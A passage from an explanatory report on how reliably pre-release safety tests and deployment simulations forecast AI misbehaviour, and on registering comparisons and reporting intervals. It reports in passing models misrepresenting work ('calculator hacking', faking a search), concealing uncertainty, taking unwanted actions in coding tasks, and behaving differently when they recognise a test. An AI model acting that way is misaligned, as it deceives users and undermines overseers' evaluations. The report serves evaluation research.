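| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 26.1 to 14.3 | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% to 2.9% | 26.2 to 15.9 | 24.9 to 15.9 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 56.2 to 37.8 | 53.0 to 88.7 |

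Half of the misses are ties on extremism, where no model failed any prompt. A tie predicts no direction, and the researchers counted it as wrong. Without the ties, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 7 times out of 10.

The simulation could also easily have predicted the direction of all three changes in extremism correctly by luck. If it used all of the roughly 200,000 available conversations, its extremism forecasts differ by only about one flagged answer from one model to the next.

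The case against the difficult prompts therefore depends heavily on violent wrongdoing, where they twice predicted the wrong direction of change and the simulation predicted the right one both times. Under the same assumption about sample size, flagged answers in the simulation fell from about 52 to 29 and from about 52 to 32, and drops this large would rarely occur by chance.

### Noise or the wrong prompts?

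The difficult prompts could have missed these changes because there were too few of them, or because they don't resemble what people ask ChatGPT.

Noise could explain every miss in the table. OpenAI's published extremism scores are consistent with a test of only 53 answers, too few to detect a change in something that happens a few times in 100,000 answers. For violent wrongdoing, a test would need about 2,900 independent prompts per model to tell a rise from 2.1% to 2.9% apart from chance. It would need about 410 for the rise from 1.8% to 4.1%, and about 520 for the fall in unsafe sexual content. The study doesn't give the number of prompts in these tests.

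The rates from real traffic are noisy too. A rate of 0.8 per 100,000 is only one or two flagged answers in 200,000, so the fall in extremism between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 may not have been a real change. GPT-5's rate of 0.1 is too low to have come from 200,000 answers, so readers can't work out the exact counts.

The best evidence that the difficult prompts are unrepresentative is that results on them correctly predicted the direction of one change but greatly overstated its size. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe answers about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero on these prompts, but by only 14% in real traffic, from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. The scores of the last three models fit a test with 104 answers. On a test of that size, failures fell from eight to none, and chance would produce a drop that large less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.4 apparently improved much more on those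 prompts than on the requests that lead to most of the unsafe answers in ChatGPT.

This is to be expected when prompts are chosen because earlier models failed on them. The warning about average traffic, which OpenAI had already included in its GPT-5.2 card, applies only to the level of the rate, so readers may still assume that if the rate falls on the test, it also falls in actual use.

The simulation started from real conversations and also forecast a fall of about a third in sexual content, so unrepresentative prompts don't explain why the forecast was wrong. Something else must have raised the rate in ChatGPT, such as a change in what users asked or in the system prompt.

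OpenAI could separate the two explanations by rerunning the old and new models on many more difficult prompts, chosen in the same way. If the test still predicted the wrong direction of change for violent wrongdoing, noise would no longer be a plausible explanation.

Test recognition is a less likely cause here because the difficult prompts come from real conversations, although models often behave differently when they recognise a test. A detector classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from several conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The difficult prompts were not among those conventional tests.

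### A forecast of no change

The researchers registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 with a public registry. The first was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The second was that it would forecast them better than forecasts based on the difficult prompts.

They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If *p* is the forecast rate and *q* the observed one, the penalty is

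−[ *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*) ]

and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. To test whether one method's average penalty was lower, they reversed the sign of the difference in each category, in every possible combination, and counted how often the result favoured the simulation at least as much as the real one did.

They also changed the forecasts. They registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found and corrected two errors in the registered comparison figures. The table gives the *p*-value at each stage.

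| Forecasts | Simulation beats no change | Simulation beats difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation never significantly beat the assumption of no change. It first appeared to have a better average penalty because the registered rate of invented facts for GPT-5.2 was mistyped as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. After the correction, its average penalty was slightly worse than that of the no-change assumption (*p* = 0.6567).

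The p-value for the comparison with difficult-prompt forecasts is only just below 0.05, and Williams and colleagues say the result should not be called confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The difficult-prompt forecasts were also a weak baseline, because they fitted a two-parameter line to just three earlier models in each category to forecast real rates from difficult-prompt scores.

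OpenAI's public summary compares the simulation with the old rates only for categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than the old rates in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Reporting only the large changes favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

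The study also reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across 60 pairs of category and model. The correlation is this high mostly because some categories of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the study's figures give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

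### The 21-fold miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 answers to 1.7. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A confidence interval would not have shown that the rate could be this high, because sampling error around a forecast of 1.7 is far too small to reach 35.

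To find the cause of the errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 again using openings from its own conversations. Any remaining difference from real traffic had to come from the simulation itself, for example from tools that behaved differently. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error from using GPT-5.2's conversations would have been about 2.5-fold.

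OpenAI considers this encouraging, since engineers can fix a faulty simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But it puts the typical error at 1.5-fold, as large as the changes the study counts as important, and accepts that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method now.

### Rates that move without a new model

Misbehaviour rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use. In the typical category, these weekly changes were larger than the change from one model to the next. In the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger, sometimes by a wide margin.

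Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI was updating system prompts and making other adjustments during these weeks. Chance probably contributed too. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations cover about 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week, so a misbehaviour with a rate of 20 per 100,000 would appear only about three times in a week's sample.

Even so, the finding matters for any claim that a new version is safer. A developer could compare a good week for the new model with a bad week for the old one and report an improvement that the new model did not cause. To avoid this, the developer could run both models on the same conversations or show the old model's weekly range beside the new rate.

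### How much an improvement on the test is worth

Ten of the 27 comparisons showed an improvement on the difficult prompts. In real traffic, the rate of unsafe answers fell in seven of those ten and rose in three. Some of the changes in traffic were tiny, such as a fall in unsafe self-harm answers from 5.5 to 5.0 per 100,000, so seven out of ten is only a rough guide to how often improvements appear after release.

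A better score on these tests therefore seems to be weak evidence that users will see fewer bad answers, and even weaker evidence of the size of the drop. It is much better evidence that the developer has fixed the known problems the tests cover.

The study doesn't show whether this holds for the rarest and most serious harms. OpenAI says the simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and none of the 20 categories is specifically for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The difficult prompts may be more useful for these harms, because testers can aim them at rare, dangerous situations. The researchers suggest that later simulations could include a larger share of risky conversations and then adjust the estimated rates to account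 for this.

The third registered hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT answers. The audit found none, but the conclusion assumes that the audit would have detected any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking, which the audit would have detected before GPT-5.1's release.

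The researchers also don't report whether Anthropic's or Google's tests predict real use any better. Outsiders can't run the full method because they don't have the private conversations. The researchers tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these per model, their predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right in 63.9% of cases, better than chance. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The researchers could check these predictions only against OpenAI's real rates, so WildChat could be a worse guide to other companies' models.

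### Forecasts in later system cards

A forum post about the study, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argues that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI has since published forecasts, but so far little about how they compared with results after release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average. It gives expected rates, such as 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers. OpenAI compared simulations of the two models so that errors common to both simulations would partly cancel.

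OpenAI found four changes that it considered statistically significant, using a threshold of 0.1. Sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, while bad responses on mental health fell by about 40%, misrepresented work by about 30% and concealed uncertainty by 10%. OpenAI says it did not correct for multiple comparisons. If it tested the same 20 categories as the study, about two would pass the 0.1 threshold by chance.

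Results on the card's difficult prompts differ from those in the simulation. On sexual content, Sol scored 0.948 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.944, which looks like a slight improvement. The clearest decline was on gore, from 0.800 to 0.708, but the simulation showed no significant change there. Determining which results were right would require data from real traffic.

OpenAI also reports how closely a simulation of GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.5's real traffic, and how much of the mismatch could be noise. If the simulation flags *a* answers and real traffic yields *b*, the ratio of the two rates should stay within a factor of

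e^( 1.645 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*) )

about 90% of the time when the true rates are equal. With 20 flagged answers in each, the factor is about 1.7. For disallowed content, the typical error was 1.2-fold and mostly consistent with noise. For misaligned behaviour it was 1.5-fold, and several categories fell outside the noise range.

That checks the simulation against a model already in use, not a forecast made before release. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it says it can't fairly check them because it has since changed the simulation so much. It promises to prioritize such checks. The closest example in the July card comes from monitoring use by OpenAI's own staff. The simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions in coding work more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says it saw increases "of similar magnitude" in that monitoring.

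For the September GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI again simulated coding work by its staff. The card reports a 53% fall in serious flags and gives the counts, 34 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 tasks. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. For the smaller GPT-6 Sol, the counts were 42 and 66 on 50,319 tasks, a reduction of 36% with an interval of about 6% to 57%.

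Both intervals assume that the models behaved as they would in real work. Astra's reasoning showed signs of treating the task as a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

The card's safety and alignment sections contain no forecast for ChatGPT and no comparison of July's forecasts with what happened. By then, GPT-5.4 was still the only model for which OpenAI had published both the real ChatGPT rates and forecasts made before it had seen them.

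## Can comparisons between versions be registered before the results are known?

Researchers already register comparisons between models before they see the results, and a developer could do the same for two versions of its own model. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 seem to be the closest any developer has come to doing this. Pre-registration means making a dated record of the comparisons, measures and decision rules before anyone sees the results. It addresses the risk that a developer will choose what to report based on the results, which an interval doesn't correct for.

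A developer that compares two equally safe versions on five independent prompt sets has a 12% chance of finding a significant improvement on at least one. If it reports only that set, readers can't tell from the interval that it tested the others. Choosing among training snapshots, graders and baselines raises the chance further. This can happen without any cheating, because a team will naturally look for a fault in the test after a disappointing result and probably won't look as hard after a good one.

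The effect of scoring choices alone can be larger than a real difference between versions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that picks the final answer out of a model's text, and the score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, looked at recent system cards from large developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found very little about why the developers had picked the benchmarks they reported, or whether they had run others and left them out.

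### What a developer would register

Kaur wants developers to register the categories of harm, the failure rates a test should be able to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, provide a more detailed form for researchers. It covers the exact prompts and settings, the treatment of unreadable answers, and a rule for choosing the model that is precise enough for an outsider to apply. A hypothetical comparison between two versions might look like this:

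| Item | Example entry | What the developer can no longer choose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The version on sale on the filing date, and the snapshot that the developer plans to release | The baseline or the snapshot |
| Prompts | 2,500 harmful requests, sealed on the filing date | Which prompt set to report |
| Grader | A named model with fixed instructions; unreadable answers count as unsafe | A more lenient grader |
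| Primary measure | Share of unsafe answers, with the consumer system prompt | The category or setting with the best result |
| Margin | One percentage point | How large a decline to call small |
| Sample size | One answer to each prompt from each version | When to stop testing |
| Analysis | Upper 95% bound on the rise in unsafe answers | The statistical test |
| Decision rule | Release if the bound is below one point; otherwise retest once on new prompts, then delay | What to do about a bad result |

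Software can enforce the last row of the table. *Alteron* (2026) presents a tool that compares versions of text classifiers. With thresholds set in advance, the tool flagged 16 regressions across three successive updates of one model, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

### Showing that a new version is not much worse

A developer can use a non-inferiority test to show that the new version is worse by less than the margin, if it is worse at all. An equivalence test also rules out an improvement larger than the margin, which a developer rarely needs to do for harmful requests. Let *D* be the observed rise in the unsafe rate, SE its standard error and *m* the margin. The new version passes the non-inferiority test if

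*D* + 1.645 × SE < *m*

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. A version that is truly worse by exactly *m* would pass 5% of the time, and one that is worse by more than *m* would pass less often.

A developer that reports "no significant regression" has checked something else, namely that

*D* − 1.96 × SE < 0

A larger standard error makes this condition easier to meet and the non-inferiority condition harder to meet. In every row of the table below, the old version fails on 2.0% of prompts and the new one on 2.5%. The prompts are independent, and each version is tested on a separate set.

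| Prompts per version | 95% interval for the rise | Upper one-sided bound | "No significant regression"? | Less than one point worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2.4 to 3.4 points | 2.9 points | Yes | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −0.8 to 1.8 points | 1.6 points | Yes | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 0.1 to 0.9 points | 0.8 points | No | Yes |

Only the largest test shows that the new version is less than a point worse, and it is also the only one that finds a significant regression. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting regressions would do best to run small tests.

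*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which a new model's true score is 0.20 worse than the old model's, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A developer that releases the model unless it detects harm beyond the tolerance would release it 55.8% of the time, compared with 0.083% under a non-inferiority rule. On the same assumptions, a developer that ignored statistics and only checked whether the observed drop was within the tolerance would release it about 7% of the time, so the "no detected harm" rule is more lenient than using no statistics.

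The number of prompts for a non-inferiority test, with 80% power and two equally safe versions, is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the failure rate. For a 2% failure rate and a one-point margin, this gives about 2,420 prompts per version. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 9,700. If the new version is really half a point worse, the developer needs about 10,900 to show that the decline is less than one point.

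Testing both versions on the same prompts also reduces the number of prompts needed. Singh replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) with the share of items on which the two models disagree. If both versions fail on 2% of prompts and half of those failures are on the same prompts, they disagree on 2%, and about 1,240 shared prompts are enough. Singh offers the formula for equivalence tests, but the resulting counts give such a test only about 60% power, because it must show that the difference is both above the lower end of the margin and below the upper end. A developer would need about 39% more prompts to reach 80% power.

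### Choosing the margin

A one-point margin can allow a large relative increase in failures. If the old version fails on 2% of harmful requests, the new one could fail almost 50% more often and stay within the margin. If the old version fails on 0.2%, the new one could fail nearly six times as often. For rare harms, a developer would do better to set the margin as a ratio.

The equivalence margin also has to be set before the results are known, because anyone can find a margin that a finished test would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its null results could have met, but warns that these are not findings of equivalence because the margins come from the data. One margin was so wide that the result counts as inconclusive.

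*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of five points to compare eight models that had scored about equally. The researchers chose five because the gap between that group and the better models was 30 to 48 points. They also reported results for margins of three and seven points, so readers who disagreed with five could see whether the choice changed the results.

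Stating a margin in advance seems to be unusual. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to need less computing power, was as good as the original. None included a margin stated in advance, and five came with too little information for a reader to assess them numerically. Singh doesn't say any of the claims are false. A statement in a system card that a new version performs "comparably" is the same sort of claim and could be audited in the same way.

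The plan should also state whether the new version must pass in every policy area or only on average. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), a framework for teams that use language models in fields such as criminal justice, requires a minimum score on every dimension because an average can hide a failure on one. This is sensible but requires many more prompts. If nothing has changed between versions and each of 16 areas has an 80% chance of passing, all 16 will pass only about 3% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the developer would need about 5,800 prompts per version in each area, assuming a 2% failure rate, a one-percentage-point margin and independent results.

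The developer should also register a comparison with a fixed older version as a baseline, because small declines can add up over several releases.

Drug trials already register comparisons before the results are known. Kaur writes that regulators once took the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and that failures such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for registered trials with adequate statistical power. According to Carro and colleagues, a regulator in most jurisdictions must now approve the methods and analysis plan in advance. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) describes an equivalence margin as a range that researchers define at the start of a trial, within which any difference is clinically unimportant.

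### Registering a test for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues tested whether registration stops p-hacking, which is adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. They considered researchers who use language models to label data, for instance to judge from food diaries whether people ate less. Such a researcher can reword the prompt or change the settings until the labels support the hypothesis. Ordinary registration offers little protection because the model is already available, so the researcher can try different prompts and settings before registering.

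They propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this on two tasks where the true answer was known. In one, models decided whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated, when presumably none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in 100 food diaries had fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. They counted a result as a "hack" if at least 3% of the reviews were judged AI-generated, or if the second day was chosen at least 53% of the time.

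The researchers first ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On March 25, 2026, they filed their plan, including the rules for which later models would count. Six eligible models came out by the end of May. The first, Grok 4.20, was released six days after the filing and served as the registered test.

| Comparison | Hacks that failed on the next model | 95% interval |
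|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 17 of 23 (74%) | 54% to 88% |
| Food diaries, all models | 32 of 44 (73%) | 58% to 84% |
| Registered test on Grok 4.20, both tasks | 6 of 7 (86%) | 49% to 97% |

The protection still worked fairly well when Thomas and colleagues considered a more cunning researcher, who registered whichever combination had worked best so far. At least 60% of that researcher's hacks still failed. Thomas and colleagues also created real effects of known size by resampling the food diaries. These effects held up on a new model about as often as they did in a repeat on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

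Many of the "hacks" in the food diaries were probably just luck. With 100 diaries, a result of 53% could easily occur by chance, and 44 of the 184 usable results reached it. If a high result on one model did not help predict the result on the next, about 76% of the hacks would have failed to carry over, close to the 73% observed. Registration is still useful, because a fresh test should expose lucky results, but the role of luck makes the study weaker evidence about deliberate manipulation that really shifts a model's answers. Both tasks were also simple two-way choices.

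Only part of this applies to developers. The study uses the model as a measuring instrument, so a result that changes with the next model is suspect. But a developer writing a release document is measuring the model itself, and a change between versions may be the finding. The researcher also has no access to the future model, whereas a developer builds it, can test it for months and can train it on prompts like the registered ones. Registering before the model exists therefore doesn't protect against a developer as it does against an outside researcher.

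The useful parts for a developer are the dated commitment, the fixed scoring rules and the precise definition of which model counts. Outside evaluators could adopt the whole procedure. An institute could file its prompts, grader and margin today and apply them to the next model each company releases.

### Who has tried it

When the UK's AI Security Institute tests a company's unreleased model, staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model, according to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The plan covers tasks, baselines, scoring, analysis and the headline statements they expect to make, but not the final prompts and settings, which staff have to tune once they have the model. The institute says this "amounts to 'preregistration'" and gives speed and quality control as its reasons. It doesn't describe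 a public, dated record that outsiders could compare with the results.

PREP-Eval, a fuller proposal by Carro and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases. The team includes staff of the European Commission's AI Office writing in a personal capacity. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, before they collect data, and file a final report that explains every departure from it. The protocol comes with six worked examples, one hypothetical and five that apply it to existing studies.

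Registered safety evaluations remain rare. Gringras, who registered a two-point equivalence margin for comparing scaffolds, calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in the field.

### Objections and replies

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the version they register may not be the one they ship. They can instead register a rule for choosing the model, as Thomas and colleagues did. Carro and colleagues suggest that developers name in advance which tests they will use to track progress during development and which they will save for the finished model. The AI Security Institute is considering doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, though it says nobody has settled how similar the proxy must be to the finished model.

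Saving a test for the end works only if the developer uses it once. A version that is exactly one point worse has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts if, after each failure, the developer adjusts it without making it safer and retests it on new prompts. The plan should limit the number of attempts, and the developer should report how many it used.

A more serious worry is that registration could reveal the test prompts, and a developer or attacker who knows them can prepare for them. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. But a registration doesn't have to be public. Carro and colleagues would let evaluators file it privately, or share it only with a secure third party or review board. The Alteron team stored its test set with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. A developer could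 publish the hash of its prompts on the filing date and show the prompts to an auditor later. The auditor could then recalculate the hash, which would not match if any prompt had changed.

A developer could file 20 different sealed plans and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that the AsPredicted registry blocks near-duplicate filings and that the Open Science Framework registry makes filings public after an embargo. Neither safeguard would work well for hashes, because nearly identical plans have completely different hashes and publishing a hash doesn't reveal the plan. A confidential filing with an outside evaluator seems better, because the evaluator can read the plans and count them. Kaur also wants independent bodies to hold the test prompts, which would make it harder for developers to train on them.

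Some safety testers doubt that they can plan at all, since new models misbehave in new ways. Carro and colleagues answer that registration allows exploration and only makes clear which analyses the evaluators planned and which they added later. A developer could register a fixed core of tests and label everything else exploratory. Komarla and Szymanski let teams revise their criteria with each version, but compare scores only on the criteria that stayed the same.

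Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol may do more harm than good for very rushed or purely exploratory work, and for routine tests with standardised methods and decision criteria. A developer could argue more convincingly that its harmlessness table is routine in this sense if developers didn't keep changing their graders and prompts between releases, and if they published their criteria for an acceptable result.

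A developer can amend a registration, and sometimes should. Gringras found that the questions registered as a test of sycophancy didn't measure it, so he added a new set in a dated addendum and kept the old questions as a control. Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 but kept the categories, the measurement period and the statistical tests. Readers could follow that change and the later corrections because the earlier versions were on file.

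## What should a release document print, and who requires it?

For each safety rate, a release document should give the number of unsafe answers, the number of answers graded, a labelled 95% interval, and the change from the previous version with its own interval. Several groups of researchers have written reporting standards that cover parts of this list. The main laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York require developers to assess serious risks and disclose some information about them, but none expressly requires a public confidence interval.

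### What the proposed standards cover

Most statistical advice on reporting AI tests goes back to Miller's 2024 paper. Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer tests at the time. He named one recent exception, Meta's Llama 3 technical report, which gave simple confidence intervals for several tests.

Later proposals cover the whole report, of which statistics are a small part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a short card for general-purpose models. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* project collects published results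 in a common format and flags what is missing. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues for rules for conference papers that call an advanced model safe. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme.

| Proposal | Number of prompts | Uncertainty | Change from the previous version |
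|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Work out in advance how many the test needs | Standard error with each score | Difference, its standard error, and the correlation between the two models' scores |
| McCaslin and colleagues | State the number of test items | Give uncertainty measures and the number of runs | Not on the summary checklist |
| Dhar and colleagues | No field on the sample cards | No field on the sample cards | No field on the sample cards |
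| *Evaluation Cards* | Not one of its four warning signals | Not one of its four warning signals | Flags differences in set-up, and scores that diverge between sources |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Publish the prompts where that is safe | List uncertainty from restricted access, changes to the model and similar causes | Not in the list of claims that authors submit |
| Anthropic's wellbeing guide | At least 100 for complex conversations, 1,000 for single messages | "Statistically meaningful" results; average several attempts | Not mentioned |

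Only Miller covers comparisons between model versions, which are the claims that release documents make most often. The others mostly address whether a model has crossed a threshold for a dangerous capability, and its predecessor's score matters less for that question.

McCaslin and colleagues come closest to a standard that a safety table could use, with a checklist of more than twenty questions for each test. Besides the number of items and the uncertainty, it covers whether anyone compared the automatic grader with human graders, what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. They also want developers to disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment and whether anyone notably disagreed. They think extending the standard to other subjects would be relatively straightforward. For safety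 rates, it would also need to cover the change from the previous version and which prompts share a source. Its main limitation, which they acknowledge, would remain. The standard assesses how well a developer reports a test, so a poor test with a thorough description could do well.

The template for the sample cards from Dhar and colleagues has no space for a count of test prompts, so readers can't work out a score's margin of error from the card. The safety section for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model, has one row, which gives a score of 80.6 on a test called Tülu 3 Safety and marks the metric "N.A." If 80.6 were the percentage of independent prompts that the model handled safely, the 95% margin of error would be 7.8 points with 100 prompts and 0.8 points with 10,000. On the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, every entry in the safety section is "N.A."

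Dhar and colleagues want cards to be easy to write and don't want to force developers into expensive tests. Those are sensible aims, but reporting the number of prompts requires no extra tests, since the developer already needed it to calculate the rate. They also want every report to come with a form for challenging its claims, a named team that must respond, and published deadlines. This would help more with missing intervals, because a customer could use the form to ask how many prompts were behind the 80.6.

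Vishwarupe and colleagues ask authors to list each safety claim with the uncertainty that comes from restricted access, changes to the model, the methods used to draw out its abilities, and differences between the test and real use. They do not list sampling error. One of their example claims is "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench", which they want reported with the prompts, judging method, model version and scoring rules. HarmBench has 400 prompts, so if the model answered each one once, the 95% interval would be about 91% to 96%. A reader who has the prompts can count them and calculate this interval, but it would be simpler to print it.

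Their most useful principle is that a claim should go no further than the evidence others can check. If authors can't share the evidence even in confidence, they may mention the result as background but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. A developer could apply the same rule to safety rates. If it reported neither a count nor an interval, it could write that the new version scored 98.7% on its test, but not that the new version is safer.

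The proposal would bind only people who submit papers to NeurIPS, so it wouldn't cover system cards. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the conference still has influence because system cards cite its papers and because other conferences copied its earlier rules on reproducibility and ethics. That influence is likely to be slow, since NeurIPS already asks its authors about error bars and much of the field still leaves them out.

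### How real reports score

Published results fall well short of these standards. *Evaluation Cards* checked its database for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature and the prompt template. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where both a developer and a third party had reported a result, the third parties had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. The original reports may include some settings that are missing from the database, and the figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, not just safety.

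The same project found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers usually can't compare a score with anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. An interval for sampling error would not account for differences in how the organisations ran the test.

Reports on dangerous capabilities have also scored poorly. The 2025 check, which used a list much like the STREAM checklist, found that the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met few of the criteria. Companies averaged 40 out of 100 on a wider measure, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. None of these scores gives the share of published safety rates that have an interval, though Kaur's small review of nine disclosures comes closest.

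*Evaluation Cards* attributes the gaps to practical problems with checklists, which take effort, repeat work developers have already done for their system cards, and have rarely caught on. Its format therefore makes every field optional and is filled in automatically where possible. That makes it easier to adopt, but a developer can leave out the number of prompts and still have a valid card. An optional field would mostly help developers who already wanted to report uncertainty.

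Even without an interval, the format would help by tracing each score to the exact test and measure behind it. In the team's example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" comes from MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. A reader who knows the size of the test can calculate at least a rough interval.

### Anthropic's advice and Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's advice is unusually specific, and its own cards contain enough numbers to compare with it. Its November 2026 recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety tests define a safety test as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. A plain safety rate leaves out severity because it counts a mild lapse and a dangerous one equally. The wellbeing guide recommends including cases of differing severity so that researchers can report results for each level.

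The guide's minimum sample sizes are rough, as Anthropic says. With 1,000 independent single messages and a safety rate of 99%, the 95% margin is about 0.6 points. That is precise enough to describe one model, but a test of this size would usually miss a halving of the failure rate. With 100 independent conversations and a rate of 85%, the margin is 7 points. If two versions are each tested on their own 100 conversations, the rate would have to fall to about 69% for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. A researcher who follows the guide can therefore estimate roughly how well a chatbot handles difficult conversations, but often can't tell whether the next version is better at them.

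Anthropic's main test of harmful requests is far larger than the guide suggests, but some of its other tests seem to be smaller than suggested. In the card for Fable 5.1, the margin on conversations about suicide and self-harm is 14 points, which at a rate of 60% corresponds to about 47 independent conversations. Anthropic may have run more, since related conversations carry less information, but 100 unrelated ones would have brought the margin below 10 points. The 6-point margin for child safety fits about 140 independent conversations. The election test has 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, fewer than the 1,000 that Anthropic suggests for single messages. The guide is for wellbeing research, so it doesn't cover the election test, but suicide and self-harm are central to wellbeing.

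The guide never recommends reporting a confidence interval, but Anthropic's own cards often include one, which is the better practice.

Margins of error are easier to find in the cards' tables than in their summaries. The summary of Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model's rate of harmless answers to single requests was "slightly lower" than Claude Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. It also describes the election results as slightly lower, but within the margin of error. It then reports an improvement in conversations about biological weapons and regressions in those about surveillance and influence operations, without saying how these changes compare with the margin of error.

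For influence operations, the noise could be large. Suppose Anthropic used a test like the one for Fable 5.1, with sixteen scenarios and ten conversations for each, and both models behaved appropriately about 70% of the time. If all 160 conversations were independent, the change would have to be at least 10 points to exceed the 95% margin. If the conversations within a scenario always had the same outcome, it would have to be about 32 points. Including an interval in the summary, such as "down 12 points, 95% interval 2 to 22", would show readers which regressions to take seriously.

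The same practice appears in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, a website that summarises its models' results for a wider audience. Its comparison of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Sonnet 5 on political topics describes each difference in words and gives two percentages. The last column below shows the number of prompts per model at which the 95% interval around each change would exclude zero, assuming that each score is a share of independent prompts and that the two models were given separate sets of prompts.

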